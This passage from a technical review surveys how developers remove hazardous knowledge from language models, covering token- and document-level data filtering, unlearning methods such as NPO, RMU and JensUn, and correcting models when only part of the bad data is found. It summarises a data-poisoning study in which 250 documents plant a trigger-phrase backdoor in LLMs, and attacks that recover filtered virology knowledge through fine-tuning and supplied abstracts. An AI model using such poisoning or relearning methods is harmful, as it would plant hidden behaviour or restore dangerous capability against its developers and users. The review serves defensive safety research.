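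Filtering offered little protection when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed facts about viruses but not the general ability to read a passage and answer questions about it. Circuit breaking blocked this use of the prompt, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and an abstract in the prompt. Someone who can find the right paper may need little help from the model, but a model that can search the web could find the paper without the user's help.

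O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering would work as well against a general tendency, such as writing toxic text. They suspect filtering works for precise facts because a model can learn those only from a small part of the corpus. Models trained on data filtered for toxicity have sometimes been easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data.

### Filtering words inside a document

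Filtering whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject. If a long article about farming contains one paragraph of virology, filtering must either remove the whole article or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead classify every token. Their forget set was medicine, and their retain set included related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

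Token-level filtering handles a flagged token in one of two ways. Loss masking leaves the token in the text but does not train the model to predict it. Removal also does not train the model to predict the token, and replaces it with a placeholder so the model cannot use it as context for later words.

In their counts, the document filter flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77 per cent of all documents, so well over half of the documents pass the document filter with some medical text in them.

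Rathi and Radford compared the methods at different thresholds by removing between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens and training a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. At the same loss on medicine, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the compute ratio on medicine was about 0.03 after document filtering (30 times less compute) and about 0.0001 after token removal (over 7,000 times less).

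The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it seems to require extending the curve below the smallest model, as training compute in their series varies by a factor of only roughly 900. The comparison also uses raw losses, without the logit-bias correction that Shilov and colleagues apply, so part of the extra loss may only reflect low probabilities for medical words in general. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss is not an entirely fair measure here, so they also tested the models on questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and did not do noticeably worse on subjects far from medicine.

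Filtering had a smaller advantage against fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, the post-hoc method that scrambles representations, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. That advantage is much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The papers used different subjects, measures and post-hoc methods, but their filtering thresholds may also explain some of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err towards removing too much, whereas Rathi and Radford balanced precision against recall and left a good deal of medical text in the corpus.

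### How quickly bad labels spoil a filter

Rathi and Radford also flipped labels at random, marking some medical tokens as harmless and some harmless tokens as medical, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the labels were nearly right, but made less difference when they were already bad. This is the pattern to expect if a model learns most from its first examples of a subject. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, so even the most accurate labels in this experiment were some way from perfect.

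Another of their experiments is closer to the case where part of the forget set is missing. They trained on unfiltered data at first and turned on loss masking later. When masking started 40 per cent of the way through training, filtering was about ten times less effective than when it started at the beginning. In effect, the model had trained on 40 per cent of the medical text as ordinary data. Because all of that text came early, the model could forget some of it during the rest of training, so the same amount spread evenly through training might make filtering even less effective.

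A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it removes more text. Rathi and Radford found that once models were large enough, removing more tokens gave a better trade-off between losing medical knowledge and keeping other subjects, because large models can learn those other subjects from the harmless text that remains. But the aggressive filters made models of a given size worse at everything, so this approach requires enough compute to make up for the loss, and presumably a corpus large enough to leave sufficient text after filtering.

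Better labels may also be easier to get than they look. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, and these worked only slightly worse as filters than a classifier trained on token labels. They also had a small, weak classifier label the training data for a larger one. The larger token classifier outperformed the weak one, but the larger document classifier did worse. These methods help when labels are coarse or noisy, but it is less clear that they would help with a kind of forget data that none of the labels cover.

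### Whether a fixed number of missed documents is enough

A filter with 98 per cent recall misses 2 per cent of the forget data, so the number of missed documents grows with the corpus. This would make larger models harder to protect if what a model learns depends on the number of missed documents rather than their share of the training data.

The number of deliberately planted documents seems to matter. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. To plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, they added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish.

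With 250 poisoned documents, every size of model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. Souly and colleagues found that the attack also depended on the number of poisoned documents when they continued training an existing model to make it switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning.

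The 0.2 billion tokens missed in the earlier example are nearly 500 times as many as those 420,000, but this ratio doesn't measure how badly the filter failed. All 250 poisoned documents repeat the same simple association, and the trigger has no other use in the corpus that would compete with it. The hazardous documents that a filter misses each cover something different. A fact may appear in only one or two of them, and using it may require other facts that the filter removed. Learning to write gibberish after a trigger phrase is also much easier than learning virology.

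A large volume of clean data probably gives little protection here too. If 250 missed documents all explain the same laboratory technique, a model may still learn it even when the rest of the corpus is made ten times larger. A low miss rate across the whole forget set can therefore hide a serious gap, and developers should worry more about mistakes that cluster on one topic than about the same number scattered at random.

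The evidence from ordinary missed text is more encouraging so far. Rathi and Radford used the same classifiers for all their models, so the larger models trained on more missed medical text. Filtering still became more effective as the models grew, with filtered models falling further behind unfiltered ones of the same size. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, was too small to show whether this happens. A direct test would keep the number of missed documents fixed while the model and the corpus grow, and compare each model with one trained on none of those documents.

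## Fine-tuning a trained model to forget

Post-hoc unlearning needs very little compute, unlike retraining on filtered data. Singh and colleagues made a model forget 100 facts in about 15 minutes on two GPUs.

Most of these methods fine-tune the model on a sample of forget data and a sample of retained data together. Written out over the two samples, the objective that combines a forget term ℓ_F with a retain term ℓ_R is

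$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\lambda_F\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\big[\ell_F(x,y;\theta)\big]+\lambda_R\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim R}\big[\ell_R(x,y;\theta)\big],$$

where x is a prompt, y is the text that follows it, F and R are the two samples, and the developer chooses the weights λ. The retain term is either the ordinary prediction loss on retained text or a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model.

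The methods differ mainly in the forget term, which determines how hard training pushes the model away from the forget data and whether the push ever stops.

### Lowering the probability of the forget data

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Its forget term is the log-probability of the forget text,

$$\ell_F=\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

so minimising it makes every token of that text less likely. A log-probability can fall without limit, which means that the term has no minimum.

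The gradient also grows as the model forgets, so training pushes hardest on the tokens that the model has already stopped predicting. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the absolute values of the gradient on the logits add up to 2(1 − p). The total is 0.02 when p is 0.99 and 1.98 when p has dropped to 0.01. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the model's outputs can drift from where they started in proportion to the number of training steps. In its experiments, general usefulness quickly fell to zero, and forget quality improved briefly before it fell too.

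Singh and colleagues' gradient-ascent model answered none of the retained questions correctly. Gradient difference, a variant that adds a retain term, prevents this total collapse, but its forget term is still unbounded. Their gradient-difference model often repeated a single token instead of answering.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. It borrows from preference training, where a model learns to favour one answer over another, but keeps only the rejected answer. Let r be the probability of the forget text under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. Then

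$$\ell_F=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+r^{\beta}\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

$$w=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

The multiplier is 1 at the start, when r is 1, and shrinks as r falls. For example, if β is 0.1 and the probability of each token in a 20-token answer drops to about a third of its starting value, r is roughly one ten-billionth and the multiplier is 0.18. If β were close to 0, the multiplier would stay near 1 and NPO would behave like gradient ascent.

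NPO's loss can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only if the probability of the forget text does. As Toufikuzzaman and colleagues point out, training therefore keeps lowering that probability, but more and more weakly. NPO also lowers the probability of one answer without specifying a replacement. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked an NPO model about an episode in a singer's life that it had been trained to forget, and it answered with a different scandal.

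### Scrambling an internal representation

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the numbers inside the network. For each token, let z be the vector that the model computes at a chosen layer, and z₀ the vector that the original model computed there. RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert z-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert z-z_0\rVert^2,$$

where u is a random direction fixed in advance, c sets its length, and α weights the retain term. On forget text, training moves the vector towards a meaningless target. The later layers learned to read ordinary vectors, so they produce bad predictions from the scrambled one. On retained text, the second term holds the vector where it was.

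This forget term does have a stopping point, because its gradient is proportional to z − cu, which shrinks to zero as the vector reaches the target. RMU also updates the weights of only a few layers, which researchers have usually picked by trial and error. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, see this as a weakness because nothing ties the choice to where the model stores the knowledge.

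### Training towards a refusal

JensUn, Singh and colleagues' own method, trains the model to give a fixed answer, "No idea", to every forget question. It repeats the phrase and cuts it to the length of the real answer. At each position, it then minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution over tokens and one that puts all its probability on the refusal token:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

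D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when the tokens follow another. KL divergence can be infinite, but Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. JensUn's retain term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the new model's outputs and the original model's.

A refusal target gives training a place to stop, whichever divergence measures the distance to it. Singh and colleagues argue that the choice of divergence matters most at the start. If q is the probability of the refusal token, the total size of the gradient on the logits is

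$$2(1-q)\ \text{ for KL},\qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}\ \text{ for Jensen–Shannon}.$$

An ordinary model rarely answers "No idea" to a question it can answer, so q, the probability of that refusal, starts near zero. At q = 0.001, the gradient is about 2.0 for KL and 0.007 for Jensen–Shannon. The Jensen–Shannon gradient peaks at roughly 0.31, when q is about a third, and then shrinks as q approaches 1.

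The retain term has no gradient at the start, because the model is still identical to the original. With KL, the first steps are therefore large and unopposed. Singh and colleagues measured both gradients during training. They found that the KL model's answers deteriorated early and never recovered, while JensUn's two gradients stayed close in size. The formulas explain only part of this, because common optimisers rescale gradients before updating the weights.

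### How the methods compare

Singh and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with 100 questions to forget and 500 to retain. The questions cover five historical topics, including the *Challenger* disaster and the Cod Wars, and the model had learned the answers in its ordinary training. Forget accuracy treats a question as forgotten only if the model fails every rewording of it. For the win rate, a language model judges each method's answers to general requests against the original model's, so 0.5 means equal quality.

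| Method | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 2.0 | 46.8 | 57.5 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 0.27 |
| RMU | 12.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 0.37 |
| KL divergence | 1.0 | 51.3 | 58.1 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 0.48 |

NPO removed most of the answers the model was meant to forget, but it lowered the score on the retained questions by 15 points and made the model's writing much worse. RMU barely changed the score on the retained questions, which are about subjects close to the forgotten ones, but it lowered the general knowledge score by 10 points. JensUn removed all of the answers meant to be forgotten on this test and lowered the score on the retained questions by 4 points.

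The group that proposed JensUn obtained these results on a small model, and found similar results on one with 8 billion parameters. The margin was smaller on RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about famous people. When the model had to forget ten people at once, JensUn reduced forget accuracy from 78.6 to 6.1 per cent, while NPO reduced it to 50.4 per cent. But JensUn also reduced retain accuracy from 60.8 to 42.4 per cent. With 20 people to forget, JensUn's forget accuracy rose to 16.9 per cent.

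The win rate also doesn't measure how JensUn handles forget questions, because the judge sees only general requests. Peleg and colleagues, some of whom also worked on JensUn, report that it often produces gibberish on forget questions. In one of their examples, the model began the refusal "No idea", but after "No" it continued with "doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani". Their successor method, JensUn++, changes the loss on the refusal and adjusts the balance between the two terms during training. In their examples, it produces proper refusals.

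### Why forgetting damages retained knowledge

When the two sets are entangled, their gradients act on the same parameters. Let g_F and g_R be the gradients of the forget and retain terms. A small step of size η that lowers the forget term changes the retain term by about

$$-\eta\; g_F\cdot g_R .$$

If the forget and retain gradients conflict, their dot product is negative and the retain term rises. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) found a negative cosine between the two gradients for every method it tested. Among those methods, gradient difference produced the combined step that followed the forget gradient most closely, which fits the damage in the table.

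The conflict in a single step can be mild. *AIM* (2026) measured an average cosine of about −0.12 between the forget and retain gradients across the image encoder layers of a model that takes images and text as input, at the first training step. If the two gradients have the same length, a step that follows the forget gradient raises the retain term by 12 per cent of the amount by which it lowers the forget term, and these increases accumulate over hundreds of steps.

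The retain term is there to repair this damage. With both terms in the objective, each step changes the retain term by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\lambda_F\,g_F\cdot g_R+\lambda_R\,\lVert g_R\rVert^2\big).$$

The second part, the repair, depends on the size of the retain gradient. That gradient is small while the model is still close to the original, so retained performance falls until the gradient is large enough to balance the forget term. A larger λ_R brings the balance sooner, but because the dot product of the two gradients is negative, the retain term then slows the forgetting. According to *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), this dot product determines the minimum loss of retained performance for a given amount of forgetting.

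Changing the weights λ can't remove the conflict between the two terms. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) splits the gradient of a weight matrix into separate directions and proves that when the terms conflict strongly along a direction, a step along it that improves one must worsen the other. A developer can only avoid those directions or take smaller steps along them.

Fang and colleagues designed KUDA to limit how much forgetting changes a model's output on retained text. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If a change Δ to the matrix satisfies xΔ = 0 for every retained input, then x(W + Δ) = xW, and the layer's output on retained text stays the same. KUDA removes most of the part of each update that violates this condition. It leaves some of that part in because the inputs to be forgotten overlap with the retained ones, and a strict rule could leave too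 little room to forget anything. They report near-complete forgetting, with usefulness falling by 3.1 per cent on MUSE and 1.7 per cent on WMDP.

Another approach is to concentrate the forget term on fewer tokens. A passage about a virus is full of words such as "the" and "because", and making those less likely harms everything the model writes. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) therefore learns a weight for each token during unlearning, so that the forget term falls mainly on tokens that can be made less likely without making the model worse at retained text.

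BLADE, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' method, gives each token its own stopping point. Its forget term is

$$\ell_F=\frac1N\sum_t\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V-H(p_t)\big),$$

where H(p_t) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction at position t, log V is the highest entropy possible with a vocabulary of V tokens, and τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the model is uncertain enough about a token, the gradient for that token is exactly zero. Before each forgetting step, BLADE also takes several ordinary training steps on retained text. If the retain loss still exceeds a set budget, the weight on the retain term goes up quickly and comes down only slowly.

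### What the retain sample leaves unprotected

The retain gradient comes from a sample, so the retain term protects only the knowledge in that sample and any other knowledge that relies on the same parameters. This probably explains most of JensUn's large loss on RWKU, where the test questions on retained knowledge cover entirely different material from the retain data used in training.

Peleg and colleagues tested the boundary between forgotten and retained knowledge more finely. They made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the *Challenger* disaster, using a version of Singh and colleagues' training data in which the word "Challenger" appears only in forget questions. They then asked about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. The original model answered 44 per cent of these questions correctly. Four of the six unlearning methods, including RMU, JensUn and JensUn++, reduced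 that to zero. On more distant subjects, such as other accidents and space missions, RMU and the two JensUn methods stayed within about 5 points of the original model.

Better training data helped some methods a great deal. Peleg and colleagues built a new dataset in which the questions to retain include other facts about the shuttle, questions phrased like the forget questions but about something else, and harmless questions that contain words from the forget questions. Average retain accuracy rose from 23.8 to 45.2 per cent with gradient difference and from 45.7 to 49.1 per cent with JensUn, compared with 51.1 per cent for the original model. NPO forgot far better than before but retained no more.

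A developer rarely knows in advance which of a model's other knowledge fine-tuning might damage, and no sample can cover all of it. The forget sample is also incomplete when nobody has identified all the forget data.

### Harmless questions that contain forget words

Peleg and colleagues also asked which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. The original model correctly answered "L". After training on the older data, only the JensUn++ model still did. The NPO model chose "C", and the RMU model repeated the word "Answer".

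In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) use the term "retain-robustness" for the missing ability to keep answering harmless questions that include words from the forget set. They ran Thaker and colleagues' test on nine unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, with "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong answer option.

RMU reduced accuracy by 19.0 per cent relative to the original model, and RMU and two variants reduced it by 23.3 per cent on average. The six methods based on preference training did worse, reducing accuracy by 43.3 per cent on average. With NPO, accuracy fell by 50.9 per cent with one retain term and 27.8 per cent with another, so the retain term can matter as much as the forget term. With RMU, accuracy fell more when the random target was longer (a larger c).

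Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor. The forget sample repeatedly pairs certain words with a scrambled representation, and the retain sample contains those words too rarely for the model to learn an exception. The words then act as a trigger in any context. This trigger comes from the developer's own forget data rather than from an attacker.

Their remedy, random noise augmentation, changes only the retain term. They add a small random vector to the original model's representation of each retained text at one layer, and train the new model to match the result. The noise is meant to make the model less sensitive to small shifts in that representation, including the shift that a forget word causes. The method needs no list of trigger words and no extra passes through the network.

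The noise recovered 66 per cent of the lost accuracy on average for RMU and its variants, and 52 per cent for the preference methods. Recovery varied widely within both groups. It was 34 per cent for RMU itself, and 61 or 19 per cent for NPO, depending on the retain term. Scores on the hazardous questions and on ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same, but too much noise reduced accuracy again. The theory behind the method is weaker than the results, because under Dang and colleagues' formula the probability that the noise cancels the effect of a forget word is never above one half.

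Peleg and colleagues address the cause more directly by adding harmless questions that contain the forget words, but someone has to think of those words first. Neither remedy removes any knowledge, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their noise only blurs the boundary around the trigger.

### Why the knowledge often survives

The forget term measures the model's output or, with RMU, one layer's activations. Nothing in the objective measures whether the fact is still in the weights. The retain term penalises changes that affect other text, so the two terms together favour the smallest change that spoils the output on forget data. A small change near the end of the computation can do that while leaving the stored fact in place.

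In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) freeze the whole model and attach small networks to its last few layers. These networks have only about 0.01 per cent as many parameters as the model. For each token, they multiply selected internal values by a number between 0 and 1. During training on TOFU's largest forget set, the multipliers averaged between 0.01 and 0.06 on forget text and around 0.8 on retained text.

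On TOFU, a statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never trained on the forget data. On RWKU, adversarial questions recovered 5 per cent of the forgotten knowledge, compared with 25 per cent for the best competing method. All the original weights remain, so anyone who has them can detach the added networks and recover the original model, although Prenkaj and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is gone.

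Fine-tuning the weights themselves can have a similar effect, although nobody can undo it so easily. Peleg and colleagues asked about each *Challenger* fact in two directions. A direct question names the disaster and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after lift-off the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks which shuttle it was. With the older training data, which contains only direct questions, the results were:

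| Method | Facts known from direct questions (%) | Facts known from reverse questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 92 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 |

NPO and RMU had mostly blocked one route to the facts. Some of the reverse answers may be guesses, since few space shuttles have broken apart and each fact gets many attempts. But guessing can't explain why JensUn scored so much lower. When Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions to the training data, NPO and JensUn fell to zero on them, while RMU still scored 96 per cent. RMU's weakness therefore seems to come from the method as well as the data, which fits how easily RMU models relearn.

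### When unlearning redirects the router

The shortcut is easier to see in mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary network, every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router scores a set of sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Fine-tuning can lower such a model's performance on virology by erasing the knowledge in the relevant experts, or by making the router send virology text to experts that lack that knowledge.

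*SEUF* (2024) reported that standard unlearning methods tend to make routers send forget text away from the experts that had handled it. The forget term fell even though the original experts could still hold the knowledge, which the paper calls "fake unlearning". The damage to retained performance came mainly from training the wrong experts to forget. Freezing the routers did not stop the shift, because a router's choice depends on the output of the layer before it, which unlearning had changed.

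Zhu, Wei and colleagues (*GRIP*, 2026) explain why training tends to change the router rather than the experts. The router is a single matrix that controls every expert in its layer, so a small change to it has a large effect on the output. They also observed larger gradients for the router than for the experts.

Routing stability measures how much unlearning changes which experts the model uses on retained text. It is the number of experts chosen both before and after unlearning, divided by the number chosen at least once, so it is 1 if nothing changes. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, four standard methods, including NPO and RMU, reduced it to between 0.21 and 0.45.

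GRIP restricts how the router may change. Each expert j has its own row of router weights, and its score for an input x is the product of that row with x. For a change Δ_j to the row, GRIP requires

$$\Delta_j\cdot x=0\ \text{ if retained input } x \text{ used expert } j,\qquad \Delta_j\cdot x\le\tau_{j}(x)\ \text{ otherwise},$$

where τ_j(x) is the gap between the expert's score and the lowest score that won a place. The first condition keeps the score of every expert in use. The second lets the scores of unused experts move, as long as none of them displaces a chosen one. The experts' own weights remain free to change. Zhu and colleagues enforce the conditions approximately on each batch during training, or correct the router once at the end.

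Routing stability rose to at least 0.94 with every method. For RMU on the cybersecurity questions, retain accuracy rose from 35 to 65 per cent, while forget accuracy stayed near chance. GRIP's models still lost some general ability: their MMLU scores fell by 10 to 14 per cent, compared with 31 per cent without the constraint.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the experts still held the forgotten knowledge by overriding the router and sending questions about that knowledge to experts it had not selected. Accuracy rose from 26 to 37 per cent after standard unlearning, from 25 to 33 after SEUF's remedy, and from 24 to 27 after GRIP. Chance is 25 per cent, so the attack recovered only a modest amount even after standard unlearning. The comparison still supports the idea that changes in routing caused part of the forgetting.

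GRIP's conditions apply only to retained text, so the router may still redirect forget text unless doing so would also change the route of a retained input. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) notes that the retain term may include few tokens that reach the experts unlearning changes most, because forget and retained text may use different experts. Its method gives those tokens more weight. Neither method prevents fine-tuning from hiding knowledge inside an expert, as it can in an ordinary network, and forcing a question through that expert would not reveal the hidden knowledge.

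## Removing data after training when only part of it is identified

If a developer has found only some of the forget data, the rest stays in the retain set, and the retain term in post-hoc unlearning keeps training the model on it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem for manipulated or mislabelled training data.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset D and then discovers that part of it, F, is corrupt. The developer has identified only K, a subset of F, so the labelled fraction is |K|/|F|. Corrective unlearning starts from the trained model, D and K, and tries to undo the effect of all of F. Goel and colleagues assume the easier case, in which K is a random sample of F. This would be true if the developer checked a random part of the training data and found every corrupt example in it.

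They measure the model's accuracy on the inputs that the corruption affects and on all other inputs. A successful method makes the model better at the affected inputs, so that it recognises a cat as a cat again. Removing a capability should instead make the model worse at the forget set, so these results carry over only partly, but both tasks involve forget data that nobody has labelled.

### Why retraining is no longer the right reference

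Retraining from scratch without the identified data gives a model that has still trained on the rest of the unwanted data. The right reference is a model trained on none of the unwanted data. A developer can't produce that model without finding all of this data, but researchers who planted the corruption themselves can. Goel and colleagues suggest judging a method by what fraction of the unwanted data must be identified for the method to come close to this reference, for example by reaching 90 per cent of its accuracy on the affected inputs.

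Their experiments use image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes. In the first type of corruption, they planted a backdoor by turning a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of some training images and changing the labels of those images to class zero. In the second, they took two classes (cats and dogs, or maples and oaks) and gave half the images in each class the other's label. The corrupt images made up 10 per cent of the training data in the cats and dogs experiment and 1 per cent in the others. The researchers varied the labelled fraction from 10 to 100 per cent.

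Retraining did nothing to remove the backdoor when less than 80 per cent of the corrupt images were identified. Even 80 per cent was not enough, although this left only 100 of the 500 backdoored images among about 50,000. For the swapped classes, retraining worked steadily better as the identified fraction rose. Souly and colleagues found that, in language models too, a small number of poisoned documents was enough to implant a backdoor, however much clean text surrounded them.

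Methods that fine-tune on the retain set had the same problem. If the developer has found 50 of the 500 backdoored images, the other 450 make up 0.9 per cent of the retain set. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned for 1,000 steps on batches of 512 images, so each batch would contain four or five backdoored images, and the model would see each of the 450 about ten times.

One remedy is to train a detector on the known examples and use it to find the others. Goel and colleagues point out that this may be impossible when the known set is small, the data have many dimensions, and the corruption is hard to see. Their images have 3,072 numbers each, and backdoors are meant to go unnoticed. Ordinary text about a dangerous subject is not disguised, so detection should work better there, as the filters for hazardous biology suggest.

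### Weakening the weights that matter most to the known examples

Only one of the methods that Goel and colleagues tested removed the backdoor with few labels. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which other researchers had developed for ordinary unlearning, uses the retain set to measure the importance of each weight but never trains on it. The importance of weight i to a set of examples S is roughly the average squared gradient of the loss,

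$$I_i(S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ell(x,y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

SSD compares each weight's importance to the known forget examples with its importance to the retain set, and shrinks the weight if the ratio is above a threshold τ:

$$\rho_i=\frac{I_i(K)}{I_i(D\setminus K)},\qquad \theta_i\leftarrow\frac{\theta_i}{c\,\rho_i}\ \text{ if }\rho_i>\tau,$$

where c is a constant. If c is 0.01, for example, a weight with a ratio of 800 shrinks to an eighth of its size.

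The backdoored images still in the retain set lower the ratio, but it stays high enough to identify the weights behind the backdoor. If 50 of the 500 backdoored images have been identified, a weight that affects all 500 equally and no other images is 0.9 per cent as important to the retain set as to the known images. Its ratio is therefore about 110, compared with 1 for a weight that affects clean and backdoored images equally.

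SSD removed the backdoor when only 10 per cent of the corrupt images were identified. All the backdoored images share the same white pixels, so weakening the weights that link those pixels to class zero works for the unidentified images too. SSD took under 2 minutes, compared with 50 for retraining. But it lowered accuracy on other images by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while the other methods changed it by less than 1 point. The results depended heavily on the threshold and the constant, and Goel and colleagues chose the best of 50 combinations for each labelled fraction.

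SSD did not help on the swapped classes at any labelled fraction, even 100 per cent, so missing labels can't explain the failure. Goel and colleagues suspected that few weights are specific to this kind of corruption. The ratios support this, since the largest were around 800 for the backdoor but below 200 for the swapped classes. The weights that make the model confuse cats with dogs are probably mostly the same ones it uses to recognise them. A subject such as virology seems more like the swapped classes than the backdoor, because it shares so much with ordinary biology.

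### Redirecting the corruption to new neurons

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, argue that methods fail partly because of the labelled fraction, which they call the discovery rate, and partly because of regularity, or how much the corrupt examples have in common. A backdoor is highly regular, so the model can relearn the whole pattern from a few unidentified examples. Random labelling errors have no pattern, so an unidentified error mostly affects the model's answer for that one image. The swapped classes fall in between.

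This explains why retraining fails so abruptly on backdoors. It also explains why Potion, a successor to SSD, works well on backdoors but severely damages the model when the corruption is irregular. Potion weakens more and more weights until the model no longer gives the wrong labels for the known examples. If no small group of weights is responsible, it has to weaken many.

REM accepts that training on the retain set will teach the corruption again, and tries to control where in the network this happens. It has four steps:

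1. Add new neurons with random weights to the trained network.
2. Train the original neurons to forget the known corrupt examples, using NPO and no retain data. Stop when the network gives the wrong labels for fewer than 20 per cent of those examples. This damages general accuracy.
3. Repair the damage by training the enlarged network on all the data, including the corrupt examples with their wrong labels. Each image passes through all the original neurons but only a random fifth of the new ones. The known corrupt images all share the *same* fifth. Meanwhile, NPO continues to push the known wrong labels out of the original neurons.
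4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, delete the new neurons.

The shared fifth of the added neurons comes to store the corruption. REM can't assign unidentified backdoored images to this fifth, but the random fifth that each one gets includes, on average, a fifth of the shared neurons. These images can therefore use some of the shared neurons, which presumably leaves less for the original neurons to learn. This resembles absorption in localization methods, except that it happens after the original training.

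In one run with half of the backdoored images identified, the original neurons at first gave the wrong label for 99 per cent of the backdoored images. After five rounds, this fell to about 10 per cent, which is chance with ten classes. The network still produced the wrong labels when the new neurons were attached, so the corruption had moved to those neurons.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupt images, averaged over ten labelled fractions and the three kinds of corruption. The first results column shows the share of corrupt training images that the network classified correctly afterwards, and the second shows its accuracy on clean test images.

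| Method | Corrupt images corrected (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 |
| Retraining without the known examples | 53.6 | 90.5 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| NPO | 64.8 | 87.6 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 |

REM was the only method that didn't fail suddenly at some labelled fraction or level of regularity. Gradient ascent and NPO beat retraining on average because they don't train on the contaminated retain set, but gradient ascent did poorly on the less regular corruptions. A version of REM that was given the full set of corrupt images when assigning the paths did somewhat better than the real one, so some of the unidentified corruption must end up outside the channel.

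The result for random labelling errors needs a different explanation. With half of the errors identified, REM corrected about 77 per cent of all the mislabelled images, so it must have corrected more than half of the unidentified ones. It can't have generalised from the identified errors, because they have nothing in common with the rest. Some of the unidentified errors were probably stored in the neurons that REM deleted, and the network may never have learned many of them. Before unlearning, the network classified an average of 35 per cent of the corrupt images correctly, compared with almost none of the backdoored ones.

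These experiments used a network with half the usual capacity. With the full-size network, which memorises more errors, REM corrected only 65 per cent of the corrupt images, compared with 44 per cent for retraining.

All the SSD and REM results above come from image classification. REM would be much harder to use on a large language model because its repair step trains on the whole dataset again. This added about 11 per cent to the training time of a classifier that had seen every image 40 times, but a language model usually sees most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. Even a single repair pass could therefore take as much compute as the original training.

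### Ten to eighty examples of unwanted behaviour

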